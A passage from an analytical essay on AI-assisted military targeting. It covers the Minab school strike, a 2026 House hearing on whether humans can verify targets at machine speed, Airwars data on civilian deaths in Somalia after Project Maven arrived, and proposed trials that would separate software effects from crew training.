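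Politicians have made conflicting claims about AI's role. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting at all, though she wanted to know for a fact. Her statement is hard to reconcile with what officials have said about Maven. In FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two House Democrats allege that the strike was an example of AI misuse.

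Some investigators doubt that the strike was a mistake. Al Jazeera found that the school had been clearly separate from the military site for at least ten years, and asked whether the strike was deliberate. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was a war crime, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

If the cause was outdated data, the lesson depends on what AI did. If software ranked the target from a false record, it repeated a human error, and a better ranking algorithm would have done the same. If reviewers skipped a check because Maven was sending them too many targets, the fault was in how people and software worked together. If AI was not involved, the case for using more of it is stronger, since software that compares images or searches the web might have detected the school. In each case, a working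 connection between the analyst's note and the target database could have prevented the strike. The institution was responsible for that connection, and officials had neglected it for years.

Even a very accurate list can include a mistake like this one. If 99.9% of the first day's thousand targets were correct, one was wrong.

### The September hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on whether people can still verify targets at the pace AI makes possible. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

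Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that decisions this fast make it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports their testimony but gives no figures for how long American staff spent on each target in Iran.

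Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more interested in how a system fails than in how autonomous it is. He warned that a small change in the input to statistical software can change its output greatly, and that nobody may be able to work out why afterward. An experimental US Air Force targeting program had a related problem. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that it had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. An officer who saw the 90% figure would have had good reason to approve the target.

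Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for everything. AI can also check intelligence and detect changes in images, and if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that limit. Abraham's account of Gaza fits this description well. Feldstein wanted to know how far the Pentagon was "verifying the target accuracy of all these 1000s of strikes".

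The commission opened with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an army squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison's judgement saved their lives, but he could see their faces. An officer reviewing a building in a database cannot, so an extra hour helps her only if she has other information to check.

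The Pentagon has fewer people to assess civilian harm. Air Force Times reports that before the war Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. In May the department's inspector general found that a system for managing data on civilian harm had lost its funding. These cuts make Feldstein's question harder to answer, whichever software the targeting staff use.

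War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further than most of the witnesses, arguing that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. It calls on allied governments to agree now which judgements must remain human, and to use the same technology to improve the checks. That is sensible for Minab, where software could have compared a target record with public maps long before there was any time pressure. The approach would help less with a target that appears and must be hit within a minute.

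### Why the wars cannot separate team from algorithm

Recent wars don't show whether teams or algorithms matter more. That would require comparing two forces that differ only in their teaming or only in their algorithms. Russia and Ukraine differ in population, artillery, air power and foreign help as well as in drones. Israel fought an enemy with no air force, under rules that its commanders loosened on the first day. The United States and Israel had overwhelming air power over Iran, and could have hit many fixed targets with software from 2003.

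The outcome of a war is therefore weak evidence for or against either explanation. A side with excellent software and excellent crews can still lose because it runs out of shells. The causes are also hard to separate, because a rich force can afford better algorithms, more training and more missiles. All three will tend to appear on the winning side even if only the missiles matter.

Comparing one force with itself removes some of these differences. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, does this for American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date:

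| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is civilian deaths divided by strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Both increases could be effects of Maven, whose purpose included finding more targets.

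But other things changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have caused the same rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from the others. Still, the figures show no sign that Maven made strikes safer.

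A single strike can be just as hard to interpret. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, a person misjudged who was in the vehicle, but a test of detection would still record a success because the software correctly detected it.

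### A more telling comparison

An armed force could avoid the problem seen in Somalia by giving software to similar units at different times while keeping their rules for fighting the same. If harm or hit rates change only in the units that have the software, the rules are not the cause. To compare software with skill, the force would also have to vary training. Ukraine could do this with drones, since it flies huge numbers of them and already rewards units for hits they can prove on video. It would need to record misses too, because units have no reason to upload them.

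Suppose commanders choose at random which crews receive extra training, and each crew flies both ordinary drones and drones with terminal guidance, in random order. The invented results below are hits per 100 drones.

| | Ordinary drones | Guided drones |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 20 | 55 |
| Extra training | 40 | 65 |

Guidance adds 35 hits for crews with basic training, and training adds 20 for crews with ordinary drones, so the algorithm seems to matter more before accounting for cost. If guidance costs twice as much as training, the same money buys 17.5 hits through guidance and 20 through training. Once crews have guided drones, training adds only 10, because the software does some of what skilled pilots did. Real results could be quite different and would change as the enemy adapted, so the force would have to repeat the trial every few months.

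Targeting staff are harder to test, since nobody may ever learn whether a building they approved was what the record said. Airports handle a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see and counting how many the screeners catch. In an exercise, a headquarters could give its staff target records that it knows to be wrong, such as a school labelled as a barracks, mixed with correct ones. It could count how many wrong records they catch and how many correct ones they reject, then vary the software, the training and the time allowed for each target.
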